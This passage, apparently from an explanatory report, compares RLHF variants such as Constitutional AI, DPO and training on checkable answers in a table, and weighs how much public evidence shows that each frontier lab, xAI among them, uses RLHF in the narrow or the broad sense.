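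### Does the claim hold for every frontier lab?

The variants keep different parts of the 2017 method:

| Method | Who or what judges the outputs | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 method | People compare them | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback, as in *Constitutional AI* | A model compares some, people others | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers, as in early versions of Llama 2-Chat | People compare them | Yes | No |
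| DPO | People or a model compare them | No separate one | No |
| Checkable answers | A program checks them | No | Yes |

DPO and training on checkable answers share none of these three parts, so a lab's use of one doesn't imply that it uses the other. Both can measure changes against a fixed starting model, which the 2017 system did not do. DPO always does this, and training on checkable answers can do so through the KL penalty.

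Every frontier lab has likely used RLHF at some point, but published evidence of RLHF in the narrow sense is missing for one of them, xAI.

It is harder to show that every frontier lab still uses the method in 2026. Anthropic comes closest to confirming it. The company says it uses preference data in reinforcement learning and has people select preferences, but its summary doesn't confirm that a reward model connects the two. OpenAI confirms that it uses reinforcement learning but not what the grading is based on, and Google's statement about Gemini 2.5 predates its current models by more than a year. None of this suggests that any lab has abandoned human comparisons, but companies that publish so little about their training probably wouldn't announce it if they had.

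The claim that frontier labs still use RLHF is much easier to defend if the term is defined broadly, to include DPO on human choices and perhaps even supervised fine-tuning on answers that people approved. OpenAI's use of human trainers would very probably qualify, and so would the feedback that xAI collected for Grok-1. But this definition also covers LaMDA, which would make Google an adopter by January 2022 without any reinforcement learning.
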